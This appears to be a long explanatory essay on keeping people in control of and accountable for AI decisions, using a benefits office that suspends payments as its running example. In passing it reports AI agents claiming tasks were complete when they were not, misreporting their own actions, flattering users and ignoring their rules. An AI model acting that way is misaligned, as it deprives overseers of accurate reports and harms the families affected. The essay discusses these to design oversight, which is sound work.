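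The directive also covers cases like Matthias's elevator. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid liability simply by pointing out that the machine changed itself. It may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence leaves a small part of the responsibility gap open, although member states may exclude it in some circumstances.

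The evicted family would probably gain little from the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed benefit payment. If the eviction made the mother ill, she might have a claim against the supplier. To recover the rent money, the family would usually have to challenge the benefits office under administrative law. A court could order the office to pay because the parents were entitled to the money, without deciding whether anyone there had control of the software.

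## Is it always better for a person to keep control?

The benefits office could avoid much of the dispute over responsibility by returning every suspension decision to a caseworker. Whether it should depends on why it wants her to decide. She might make better decisions than the software, so that fewer honest families lose their rent money. Or it might matter in itself that a person decides, even if she decides no better. These reasons can conflict. If the software makes fewer mistakes than she does and the office keeps her in control for the second reason, some families will lose their rent money because of mistakes the software would not have made.

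### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

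The losses came from tasks where the AI alone was better than people alone. When people were better, the combination usually beat both. In one group of experiments with the same design, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people scored 55 percent, and people with the AI's help scored 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the combination scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

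Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the loss also appears in newer research on generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which hinted that the loss was fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, then combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier figure, so the loss has not clearly grown. AI agents also did the searching and reading for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

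Some individual studies show the same gap. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with help from a model that was right 90 percent of the time. They were right 76 percent of the time, but would have been right about 89 percent of the time if they had always followed the model.

How doctors use a model can affect how well they perform. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 76 percent with access to a language model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a more structured method, in which the clinician and the model each gave a diagnosis and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 percent when the model went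 first and 82 percent when they went first, compared with 75 percent with ordinary resources. The model alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

Where the law requires an official to decide, the useful question is whether AI helps her, and it often does. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked unanswered court claims with an AI assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without one. Results can also depend on what is measured. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), sleep specialists using AI typically marked individual disturbances no better than the AI alone. But when they used it as a quality check, they often did better than the AI alone on the total counts that matter for treatment.

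### When a second look adds errors

Suppose the benefits software proposes 1,000 suspensions, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, would wrongly suspend benefits for honest families. A caseworker reviews all 1,000. She corrects 40 percent of the errors, which leaves 30, but she also overturns 4 percent of the 950 correct suspensions, which adds 38. The total rises from 50 errors to 68, or 6.8 percent.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

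f < c × e / (1 − e)

In this case the limit is 0.40 × 0.05 / 0.95, so she can overturn at most about 2.1 percent of the correct decisions before she does more harm than good. If the supplier reduces the error rate to 1 percent, the limit falls to about 0.4 percent. A reviewer therefore has to become more careful as the software improves, even though she has less practice.

However, this calculation treats all errors as equally bad. The caseworker saved 20 honest families from losing their payments and let 38 cheating families keep theirs. If suspending an honest family is nine times as bad as missing a fraud, her review prevented 180 units of harm and caused 38. Her review reduces total harm as long as suspending an honest family is more than 1.9 times as bad as missing a fraud. An office that judged her only by her number of errors might remove her, even though she was protecting honest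 families, the people it most needs to protect.

Her review would also be more useful if she saw only the files where the software reports low confidence. Suppose the software is right 70 percent of the time in those cases. At the same rates of correction and overturning, her review would reduce the errors in 1,000 such files from 300 to 208, made up of 180 errors left uncorrected and 28 correct results wrongly overturned. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar benefit when people and an AI checked whether statements were factually accurate. The AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time and people 75.1 percent. When people took over only the cases where the AI's confidence was lowest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent. In those cases, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. This approach works only if the software is more likely to be wrong when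 it reports low confidence, which may stop being true when the law changes.

Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that includes its cost. Let q be the probability that the system's decision is correct, r the probability of an error after review, k the cost of the review, and L the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile only if:

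q < 1 − r − k/L

For the low-confidence files, q is 0.70 and r is 0.208, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than about 9 percent of the loss from an error. For the original 1,000 files, q is 0.95 and r is 0.068, so if all errors are equally bad, review would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

An office can also invest in its reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how AI could help American food-assistance agencies find payment errors. In this model, weak review hurt results as much as weak detection. When officials reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target if the AI detected 60 percent of detectable errors instead of 80 percent. The number was also 17 if the AI still detected 80 percent but officials corrected only 60 percent of the real errors it flagged.

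Another option is to have people decide without first seeing the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions to simulate an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in every data set, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time, whereas when the first person disagreed with a correct AI, the second person independently chose the AI's answer 71 percent of the time.

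The arrangement needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and it gives less protection against the AI's mistakes than showing people its advice does. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 percent of disagreements, while people who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. The arrangement would therefore suit a benefits office whose software is usually right, but not in the week after a new law, when the software may be wrong more often. It also has a moral advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure, which is that each final decision has been reached by at least one person through her own reasoning.

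### Do language models give better moral advice?

The experiments so far used questions with answers that researchers could check. Whether it is fair to stop a family's payments before hearing from the parents has no such answer, so researchers have mostly asked people to rate moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without saying which were which. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Dillion and colleagues, set a harder test by comparing GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly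 more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

These ratings are some evidence that the advice is good. Nobody can measure the quality of moral advice directly, and a human adviser's reputation also depends on what people think of the advice. The studies show that a language model can give reasons that ordinary readers find sound, which is useful to a caseworker who has no wise colleague to ask.

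But readers may be rewarding clear and considerate prose, much as people in the sycophancy experiments gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side. In a written dilemma, someone has also already selected the important facts, whereas a caseworker first has to notice the grandmother's letter. Researchers could learn more by changing one morally relevant fact to see whether the advice changes, then changing an irrelevant one to see whether the advice stays the same.

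Even if a model passed that test, its success would be a better reason to consult it than to let it decide. If an office let the model decide, there would still be nobody who could answer for the decision as its author. That loss matters only if there is value in people making such decisions.

### From moral agents to moral patients

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argues that AI could leave adults with little need or desire to act as moral agents, though he does not think it could take away their status as agents. A *moral patient*, such as a small child, is a being that others can wrong or benefit, but that does not take charge of the moral content of its own life. Adults are both agents and patients. The machines don't have to be hostile to weaken people's need or desire to act as agents. Danaher uses the film *Wall-E* as a satirical version of the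 argument, since its robots look after people so thoroughly that the people have become idle passengers.

Losing one area of agency need not matter much, because someone who no longer drives can still show care for others elsewhere. Danaher worries that three areas could shrink together. Machines could take over paid work, then much of the judgement in government, and then personal decisions through digital assistants. His example from government is an official who denies someone welfare because an algorithm flags possible fraud. If she does not understand the recommendation and cannot question it, she is little more than a "rubber stamp".

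He thinks this would threaten values that liberal societies depend on. Such societies restrict coercion because they regard citizens as able to run their own lives. Much moral progress has also consisted of recognising the agency of people who had been denied it, including slaves and women.

Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, replies that Danaher has shown that a temptation exists, but not that most people will give in to it. Chan cites Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Many readers say they would refuse to plug in because they want to live their own lives. Chan concedes that people who intend to resist may fail. The study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude fits Chan's view so far, since severe cases were rare. However, researchers who see only single conversations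 cannot detect a habit that grows over years.

Another objection is that keeping the caseworker in control can harm the families she makes decisions about. Suppose she would wrongly suspend 100 families and the software only 50. If the office kept her in control so that she could exercise her conscience, 50 more families would be wrongly suspended, and parents who are about to lose their home have less control over their own lives too. Danaher's argument does not require the office to do this, because it concerns how much agency people have overall. It supports leaving people enough decisions that matter, but it does not establish which decisions those should be.

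### Choices that nobody should have to bear

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, also argues that people should welcome a responsibility gap when it spares them a tragic choice. A *tragic choice* is one in which a person can't meet one moral obligation without sacrificing another. For example, if the benefits office has one emergency flat and two families have equally strong claims to it, the caseworker has to fail one of them.

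She could have chosen well and still feel regret. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, Danaher compares moral conflicts to conflicts of desire rather than conflicts of belief. Someone unsure whether he married on a Friday can check a calendar and drop the false belief, but a person who gives up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba can still miss New York. Moral obligations can linger in the same way after a choice is made.

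People cope with these choices by pretending there was no real conflict, by accepting responsibility and living with regret and blame, or by handing the choice to someone else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at disturbing material. Current machines do not appear to suffer, so Danaher thinks delegating to them can spare everyone this burden, as long as people don't then insist on tracing the choice back to a human. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that weigh the competing values, and he warns that too much delegation could weaken moral agency.

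A lottery would be simpler. Danaher agrees that lotteries suit evenly balanced claims, but argues that other choices, such as how to divide a health budget, require a system that weighs many considerations. Somebody still has to decide how much each consideration counts. That person takes on part of the burden, although she may find it easier to set a general rule than to choose between two families in her office.

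The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that managers who delegate a choice remain as responsible for the result as if they had chosen themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice is painful, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. But if the caseworker deserves no blame for choosing between the two families, her colleagues could stop blaming her without the office using a machine, although the machine would still spare her the regret.

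Organisations might also call an ordinary decision tragic to avoid answering for it. Danaher discusses critics who accuse Facebook of something similar. Its algorithms had helped advertisers reach antisemitic audiences, and the company cited their complexity in response. He suggests that organisations should have to show publicly, before they act, that a choice really is tragic, and that insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm. Even when it is good that nobody is blamed, that would not excuse poor control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would still require someone to make sure that the system for allocating flats did not ignore a disabled child.

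Whether the deposits in the suspected fraud case were loans is a question of fact. When the grandmother confirms that she sent them, the conflict between protecting public money and protecting the family largely disappears, so the case is mostly not a tragic choice.

### Delegating a choice without giving it up

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. While the ship passes the Sirens, he cannot control where it goes, but the voyage is still his own choice. In Bratman's terms, he has committed himself to a plan and protected it against a change of mind he has good reason to distrust. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that she is harsher when she is tired could ask for software that stops her from suspending payments after 4 pm.

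People can also keep ownership when they defer to someone else's judgement. To explain the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, Danaher imagines two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field and go to an arbitrator. They follow the arbitrator's ruling instead of their own reasoning, since otherwise there would be no point in asking. But each of them has a reason to defer, because they want a fair settlement and can't reach one themselves. A caseworker who relies on a colleague with long experience of disability cases is in much the same position.

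Delegation of this kind preserves ownership if the person chooses it for her own reasons, understands roughly what she is handing over and why the other party is fit to handle it, sets limits, and still answers for the result. She can meet these conditions when delegating to software as well as to a colleague. A caseworker who gradually stops questioning the fraud score has not met them, even if she sends the same letters as one who tested the score and decided when to rely on it.

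*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) finds similar limits in old stories about artificial servants, such as the golem, which give the servants bounded powers and include an explicit way to override them. Odysseus deliberately gave up his power to override his crew, but only until the ship had passed the Sirens. A person can therefore bind herself for a time without losing ownership, as long as the arrangement ends or she can reconsider it later.

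Ownership does not make the delegation fair to everyone, though. Odysseus bound himself and both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, but the parents never agreed to let software decide about their rent. If the head of the benefits office delegates carefully, she can answer for that decision, but she still has to justify it to the parents.

### Where a person's control matters most

The case for human control is stronger when people disagree about values. A more accurate model can't settle how many frauds an office should tolerate to protect one honest family. People whom citizens can criticise and replace should decide that, and legislators may fit that description better than caseworkers.

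Human control also matters when a decision-maker owes someone reasons. The parents can fairly expect an official to consider their circumstances and defend her decision to them. The office also owes them somebody who takes the decision seriously as a decision about them, and software can't do that. A caseworker with two and a half minutes for their file can't do it either, so an office that keeps a person in control for this reason has to give her more time.

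Irreversible harm is a reason for caution, but not always for human control. If a car has half a second to brake, waiting for a person's approval could cause the harm. In the benefits office, a day's delay does little harm compared with an eviction, so a person has time to review the decision. That review can be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors.

The evidence is weaker than one might expect for the common claim that people do better than AI in situations unlike its training cases. The sleep researchers give this claim as a reason to keep specialists involved, but *Confirmation bias* cites 2021 experiments in which people with AI did no better than the AI alone on unfamiliar examples in three difficult tasks. A person's advantage is probably greatest when she can get information that the software lacks. After the law on family gifts changes, for example, a caseworker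 can read the new law and telephone the grandmother.

All four considerations apply to stopping a family's payments. They hardly apply to reminding the parents that a form is due or restoring money the office clearly owes them. An office could automate both of these tasks and still require a person to decide before any payment stops.

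## What can developers do to keep people in control and accountable?

Suppose the benefits office requires a caseworker's approval before stopping any family's payments. This rule gives her little control if her screen leaves out the doubtful facts, if she has no time to read the file, or if nobody can later find out who set the threshold. Developers and managers decide most of this before she opens her first file.

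Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions describe what developers should aim for, but a programmer can't write "respond to the relevant moral reasons" into a specification. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) writes that different fields interpret the idea differently and that engineers still lack explicit guidance. He describes a method for self-driving vehicles that scores how much meaningful control each person involved could exert. Such a score can show where control is weak, but developers also need to know what to build.

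### Four properties to build in

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that engineers can work towards. The group, which includes engineers, philosophers and designers, arrived at them through discussion, not experiments. In one of their examples, which resembles the benefits office, an employer uses software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews from their words, voices and faces. The employer sets a passing score, but neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the software calculates the scores.

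The first property is a defined moral domain, a description of the situations in which the system may act. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and conditions their cars can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, because people can do things with a tool that they ought not to do, such as using a hammer as a weapon.

The benefits software can score any family with a bank account, but the office might let it recommend a suspension only if the sender of every deposit is known, nobody in the household is seriously ill, and the law hasn't changed since the software was last tested. All other files would go to a caseworker without a score. Engineers can enforce some of these limits in code, much as flight software stops a pilot from leaving an aircraft's safe range. The software can easily detect a missing sender, but an illness may appear only in a scanned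 letter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral boundaries will stay blurred, and want people to be able to decide when to depart from them and whether a task is suitable for AI at all.

People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The caseworker may read a score of 82 as an 82 percent chance of fraud, when the supplier meant that the family ranks above 82 percent of families. If only 7 in 100 families cheat, a perfect ranking would put all of them above 93, so this family would be honest. The supplier can also misjudge how fast the caseworker reads and build software that sends her 300 files in one morning.

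A third requirement is that ability, authority and responsibility match. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A caseworker who may refuse any suspension but can't see the bank records lacks ability, and an engineer who could correct the model but needs the ministry's permission lacks authority. An office could technically satisfy this rule by reducing everyone's responsibility to match their poor abilities, which would leave nobody accountable. The rule is useful only if the office treats it as a duty to raise people's abilities.

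Finally, developers should explicitly link the system's actions to the people responsible for them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want these links to work in both directions. Someone making a decision with moral consequences, such as setting a threshold, should know at the time that she is responsible for it. When harm occurs, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it.

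They suggest using a *value hierarchy*, which connects a broad value to a technical requirement through intermediate steps. The office might start from the value "no honest family should lose its home through our mistake". It could then derive the norm that a loan is not evidence of fraud, and from that the requirement that the software cannot recommend a suspension while a sender is unknown. If a later engineer wants to remove the sender field because it slows the system down, he can see in the document which value the field protects.

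A system that completely lacks any one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, according to the group, but having all four doesn't guarantee such control. Each property is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

### Whose reasons count?

A system that responds to human reasons may be responding to bad ones. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes *motivating reasons*, for which someone acts, from *normative reasons*, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The head of the benefits office may want suspensions because they increase her bonus, even though the family's honesty is a normative reason against them.

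Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. The tracking condition is based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which distinguishes people who can respond to good reasons from those who can't. An addict with irresistible cravings has plenty of motives but can't act on the good reasons for stopping.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that people sometimes have a right to act on bad reasons. If a gambler tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, it is doubtful that the car should refuse. This objection has less force in the benefits office, where the head decides about other people's money. Respecting her choices doesn't require software to help her get a bonus at the parents' expense.

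Veluwenkamp's account raises a different problem for using tracking to identify the responsible person. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a good reason for one person is a good reason for everybody. On such a theory, the family's need to pay its rent gives the head, the caseworker and the supplier's engineer the same reason to prevent a wrongful suspension. Software that responds to this reason responds to the reasons of all three, so we can't tell from its behaviour which of them is responsible.

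Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. Defenders of meaningful human control could deny that all good reasons are shared, or they could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person. He prefers the third, which is to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to describe how the system should behave.

Baum and colleagues defend the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to roles. A professor has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, even if everyone has some reason to care about their education. Similarly, the head of the benefits office has a reason, because of her post, to prevent wrongful suspensions. This argument works well for her, but less well for the supplier's engineer, whose role may not provide any reason to protect families. Veluwenkamp's solution is simpler for a developer to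 apply. The developer writes down which reasons the system must respond to, and separately names the people who will answer for it.

### When good reasons don't settle the choice

Even if everyone agrees on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not favour one option. Suppose the parents did hide some wages and owe the office 3,000. The office can recover it at 300 a month for ten months or at 50 a month for five years. The faster plan clears the debt sooner but may leave the parents short of food, while the slower plan protects their monthly budget but keeps them in debt for years.

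Even if neither plan is better, the two may not be equally good. If they were exactly equal, cancelling a trivial part of the debt under one plan would make that plan the right choice, but such a small change plainly might not do so. Kozlovski calls this situation *reasons underdetermination* and, following Joseph Raz, thinks it is common. Raz's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist.

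Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking don't solve the problem. Restricting the system to normative reasons doesn't help, because both repayment plans are supported by good reasons. A moral domain excludes some options but can still allow both plans. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have proposed ranking reasons by how close they are to the action and letting the more general ones prevail. In their example, a car lets Lucy drive because she wants to, then takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction, since safety is the more general reason. But when general reasons conflict, the system would need to quantify them, and there may be no unit for doing so. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd for an officer to calculate the ideal response to a mutiny this way.

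The problem also affects explanations. In another of Kozlovski's examples, a meal planner recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy. That is a reason to eat the banana, but it doesn't justify choosing it over the pear, which is sweet. Similarly, "ten months, because this clears the debt sooner" gives a caseworker a reason for ten months, but it doesn't justify choosing ten months over five years when the mother asks why she can't have the longer term.

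Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research but describes some candidates. The software could refuse to recommend anything in such cases, though this would make it less useful if those cases are common. Designers could choose a more precise standard, even though other standards would be just as reasonable. Or a person could commit to one option and so give herself a new reason for it, an idea Kozlovski takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

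Chang's proposal suits a benefits office less well than it suits someone choosing a career, whose commitment helps define the life she will lead. If each caseworker committed herself to her own view of debt, two families in the same position would get different terms. A published rule that sets repayments as a share of income would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would treat the families alike, and citizens could object to it. For cases the rule doesn't cover, the software could show both plans and their consequences, without ranking them, and let the caseworker record her choice.

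### Setting the terms before an agent acts

These properties are harder to achieve with an AI agent, which may take hundreds of small steps between human decisions. Baum and colleagues illustrate this problem with the research leader and her email agent. She can't approve every message, and if she looks only at monthly totals, she may notice the harm too late. They propose *anticipatory oversight*, in which she exercises most of her control before the agent acts and after it has finished.

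Part of this idea comes from Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising machines. A supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. As machines do more by themselves, monitoring becomes harder, so the supervisor has to do more of the work through planning and learning. Managers already treat human assistants in much the same way. But a manager can ask an assistant whether he sees why something matters, and the assistant has usually learned a good deal about the job from colleagues. An AI agent hasn't learned from colleagues in this way, so its user has to write more down.

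Baum and colleagues call the written result a *normative agenda*. It lists the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values that should guide it where no rule applies, and when it must ask a person. The research leader might let the agent decline meetings with strangers but forbid it from promising joint projects. She might add that students matter more than publicity, and require it to ask her before turning down the same student a second time.

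The agent then works within these terms. Suppose several correspondents ask about an unpublished manuscript, and the agent sends each of them a copy. Each message is defensible, since the person asked and the manuscript was relevant, but after half a dozen, confidential work is circulating widely. The research leader sees this only when she reads the week's messages together. She may also discover that her own view of confidentiality, which she had never written down, is stricter than her university's. She revises the agenda, and the agent starts another round.

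Baum and colleagues don't expect any agenda to be complete. Its rules are defaults with exceptions, some of which nobody will think of beforehand. For example, permission to turn down journalists may not apply when the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues therefore want agendas that people can revise quickly, without retraining the model.

People can use this procedure to learn from harm, but only after somebody has suffered it. That may be acceptable when the harm is a postponed meeting, but much less so when it is an eviction. They suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated cases, and they intend escalation conditions to bring a person back in while the agent is working. The head of the benefits office could let an agent request and sort documents under an agenda that she reviews weekly. Stopping a payment should always be an escalation condition.

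Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, each of which points to somebody who should answer for it.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example in the benefits office | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The head never wrote that loans from relatives are not wages | The head |
| Translation | The product can't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | She wrote "ask before you assume", but the product accepts only a numerical threshold | The supplier |
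| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the agenda while it is working | The agent has the rule about loans and stops the payment anyway | The supplier |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda | The weekly review would have shown the mistake, but the head skipped it | The head, or the supplier if the records are unreadable |

They also consider the objection that this paperwork would create an illusion of control. An office could write an agenda, hold weekly reviews and file the minutes without controlling what its agent does. They reply that their framework makes the illusion easier to recognise, because a real agenda includes reasons as well as boxes to tick, and a real review looks for patterns across many actions. The user is also accountable for the harm even if she completed every form. They concede that these measures do not prevent the illusion.

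The reply is honest but incomplete, because somebody still has to check whether the control is only for show, and the head has little incentive to expose her own. Their definition of tracking suggests a better test. If the agenda controls the agent, changing the agenda should change what the agent does. An auditor could reverse one rule in a test copy of the system, such as the rule about loans from relatives, and run the same hundred files again. If the results stay the same, the agenda does not control the agent.

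Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account and have not tested it in an office. They cite a study by Natalie Shapira and others that found eleven kinds of failure in deployed agents, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. They conclude that if a high-risk agent can't meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight, the organisation should wait before using it.

### Records from the training data to the bank

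Whatever arrangement an office chooses, its staff need records they can use. The first record should cover the data and the objective: where the old files came from, who labelled them, what the model predicts, which mistakes count as worse, and who approved each choice. The evidence that such records help comes from cases, not experiments. In Amsterdam, critics could challenge the recorded fairness measure, but the city couldn't fully retrace its own analysis. Documentation also takes staff time, and it doesn't fix a bad objective. For example, the maker of the American health program knew that the program predicted cost.

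Developers should also record every handoff between systems. An agent summarising a file for another can easily drop a detail such as "sender unknown", so each record should keep the original entry beside the summary, along with the time, the software version and the rule that applied. The record should come from the system that carried out the action, such as the bank's, because agents can misreport what they did.

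People also have to be able to read these records. Baum and colleagues point out that a million justifications that no human could get through would not support oversight, even if each were correct. If 300 files a day each pass through ten handoffs, the office produces 3,000 records, and reading them at ten seconds each takes more than eight hours. Sampling is more practical, but it can miss rare faults. If a doubt about the sender gets lost in 1 file in 100, an inspector who follows 30 random files a day from start to finish has about a one in four chance of finding an example on a given day, and a nearly 80 percent chance over a five-day week.

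Detailed records also create a privacy risk for the family, because they put its bank transactions in more places where people can see or steal them. An office can reduce this risk by restricting access and by deleting the records once the deadline for an appeal has passed.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

Software can present its advice in ways that make people more likely to think about it. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making the caseworker record her own view before she sees the score. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that these functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in single-decision tasks. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the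 task unaided. A link to the grandmother's letter might make the score easy enough to check, but a list of forty weighted factors wouldn't.

These devices don't always work. Three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among participants who don't much enjoy thinking hard. This is discouraging for the benefits office, because predicting violence is more like predicting fraud than most laboratory tasks are. Holding back part of the AI's answer has also had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, but complete solutions reduced that reliance further.

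People may also dislike the designs that help them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. It also warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse. A caseworker under pressure, for example, could click "keep paying" on every file just to reveal the score.

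If a prompt makes her read the file first, she also loses much of the time the software was supposed to save. The office could limit the prompt to cases where a payment might stop, but that would work only if she had time to read the file for every suspension the software proposed.

### Options that work, and time to use them

A reviewer also needs more options than "suspend" and "continue". The benefits screen could let her pay the landlord directly, keep paying while she requests documents, pass the file to a specialist, or halt all similar suspensions when she notices a pattern. But more options are not always better, since people with a single option made the best decisions in the drone experiment. Extra options make the most sense where they protect somebody and the reviewer has time to compare them.

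Her choice must also have an effect. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, recommend giving people more authority as the risk increases. AI could handle routine tasks alone, propose decisions under supervision where the risk is moderate, and only assist where it is high. They add that a person's correction must change the result. A developer can check this by overruling the software in a test file and following the payment to the bank, to make sure that no later step, such as a nightly update, suspends it again.

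It is easier to check whether reviewers have enough time. A reviewer with 300 cases in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds to open each file, read it, decide, and record the decision, with no time for phone calls or breaks. Since a proper reading takes half an hour, no interface can make 84 seconds enough. The office has to stop claiming that she reviews the cases unless it sends her fewer or hires more people.

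The experiment with tissue images gave only weak evidence of how time pressure affects errors. An office could measure the effect on its own staff by randomly giving reviewers 84 seconds for some practice files and ten minutes for others.

An organisation chart may not show how much authority people have in practice. A caseworker may have the formal right to refuse and still expect trouble if she does. The office can compare how often supervisors reverse refusals and approvals, and check whether people who refuse more get worse appraisals. A large imbalance would be a warning, though these figures can't prove that anyone feels free to refuse.

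### Testing the reviewer

An office can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The planted files must be copies that can't affect anybody's payments. They should also include the errors the office fears most, such as loans mistaken for wages, because a reviewer who catches misspelled names may still miss those.

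Suppose the office plants 50 wrong recommendations and the reviewer catches 15. Her detection rate is 15/50, or 30 percent, but another 50 files might have given a somewhat different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of planted errors, and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

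For p = 0.30 and n = 50, this gives an interval of about 19 to 44 percent. The office can't tell whether she catches a fifth of such errors or more than two fifths, but it can be fairly sure that she misses more than half. If she caught 60 of 200 planted errors, the rate would still be 30 percent, but the interval would narrow to about 24 to 37 percent.

The office must also count how many correct recommendations she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 planted errors but be of no use. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and she catches 30 percent of its mistakes, she can reject at most about 1.6 percent of the correct recommendations before her review adds more errors than it removes. Across the interval for her catch rate, this limit ranges from about 1.0 to 2.3 percent.

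Testing reviewers with planted errors takes up working time, and staff may resent it if managers punish a low score. The scores can also overstate how well reviewers usually perform, since a reviewer who expects planted errors will probably look harder, and frequent errors are easier to watch for than rare ones. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. It also reflects the whole review arrangement, so if most reviewers catch only 30 percent of the errors, replacing one of them will not help much.

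### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these measures for systems it classes as high-risk. Such systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that recommends suspending a family's payments would very probably be classed as high-risk.

The Act divides duties between the provider, here the supplier, and the deployer, here the benefits office. The supplier must document its main design choices, including what the system is meant to optimise. The system must record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Each party must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months may be too short for an evicted family that takes a year to find a lawyer.

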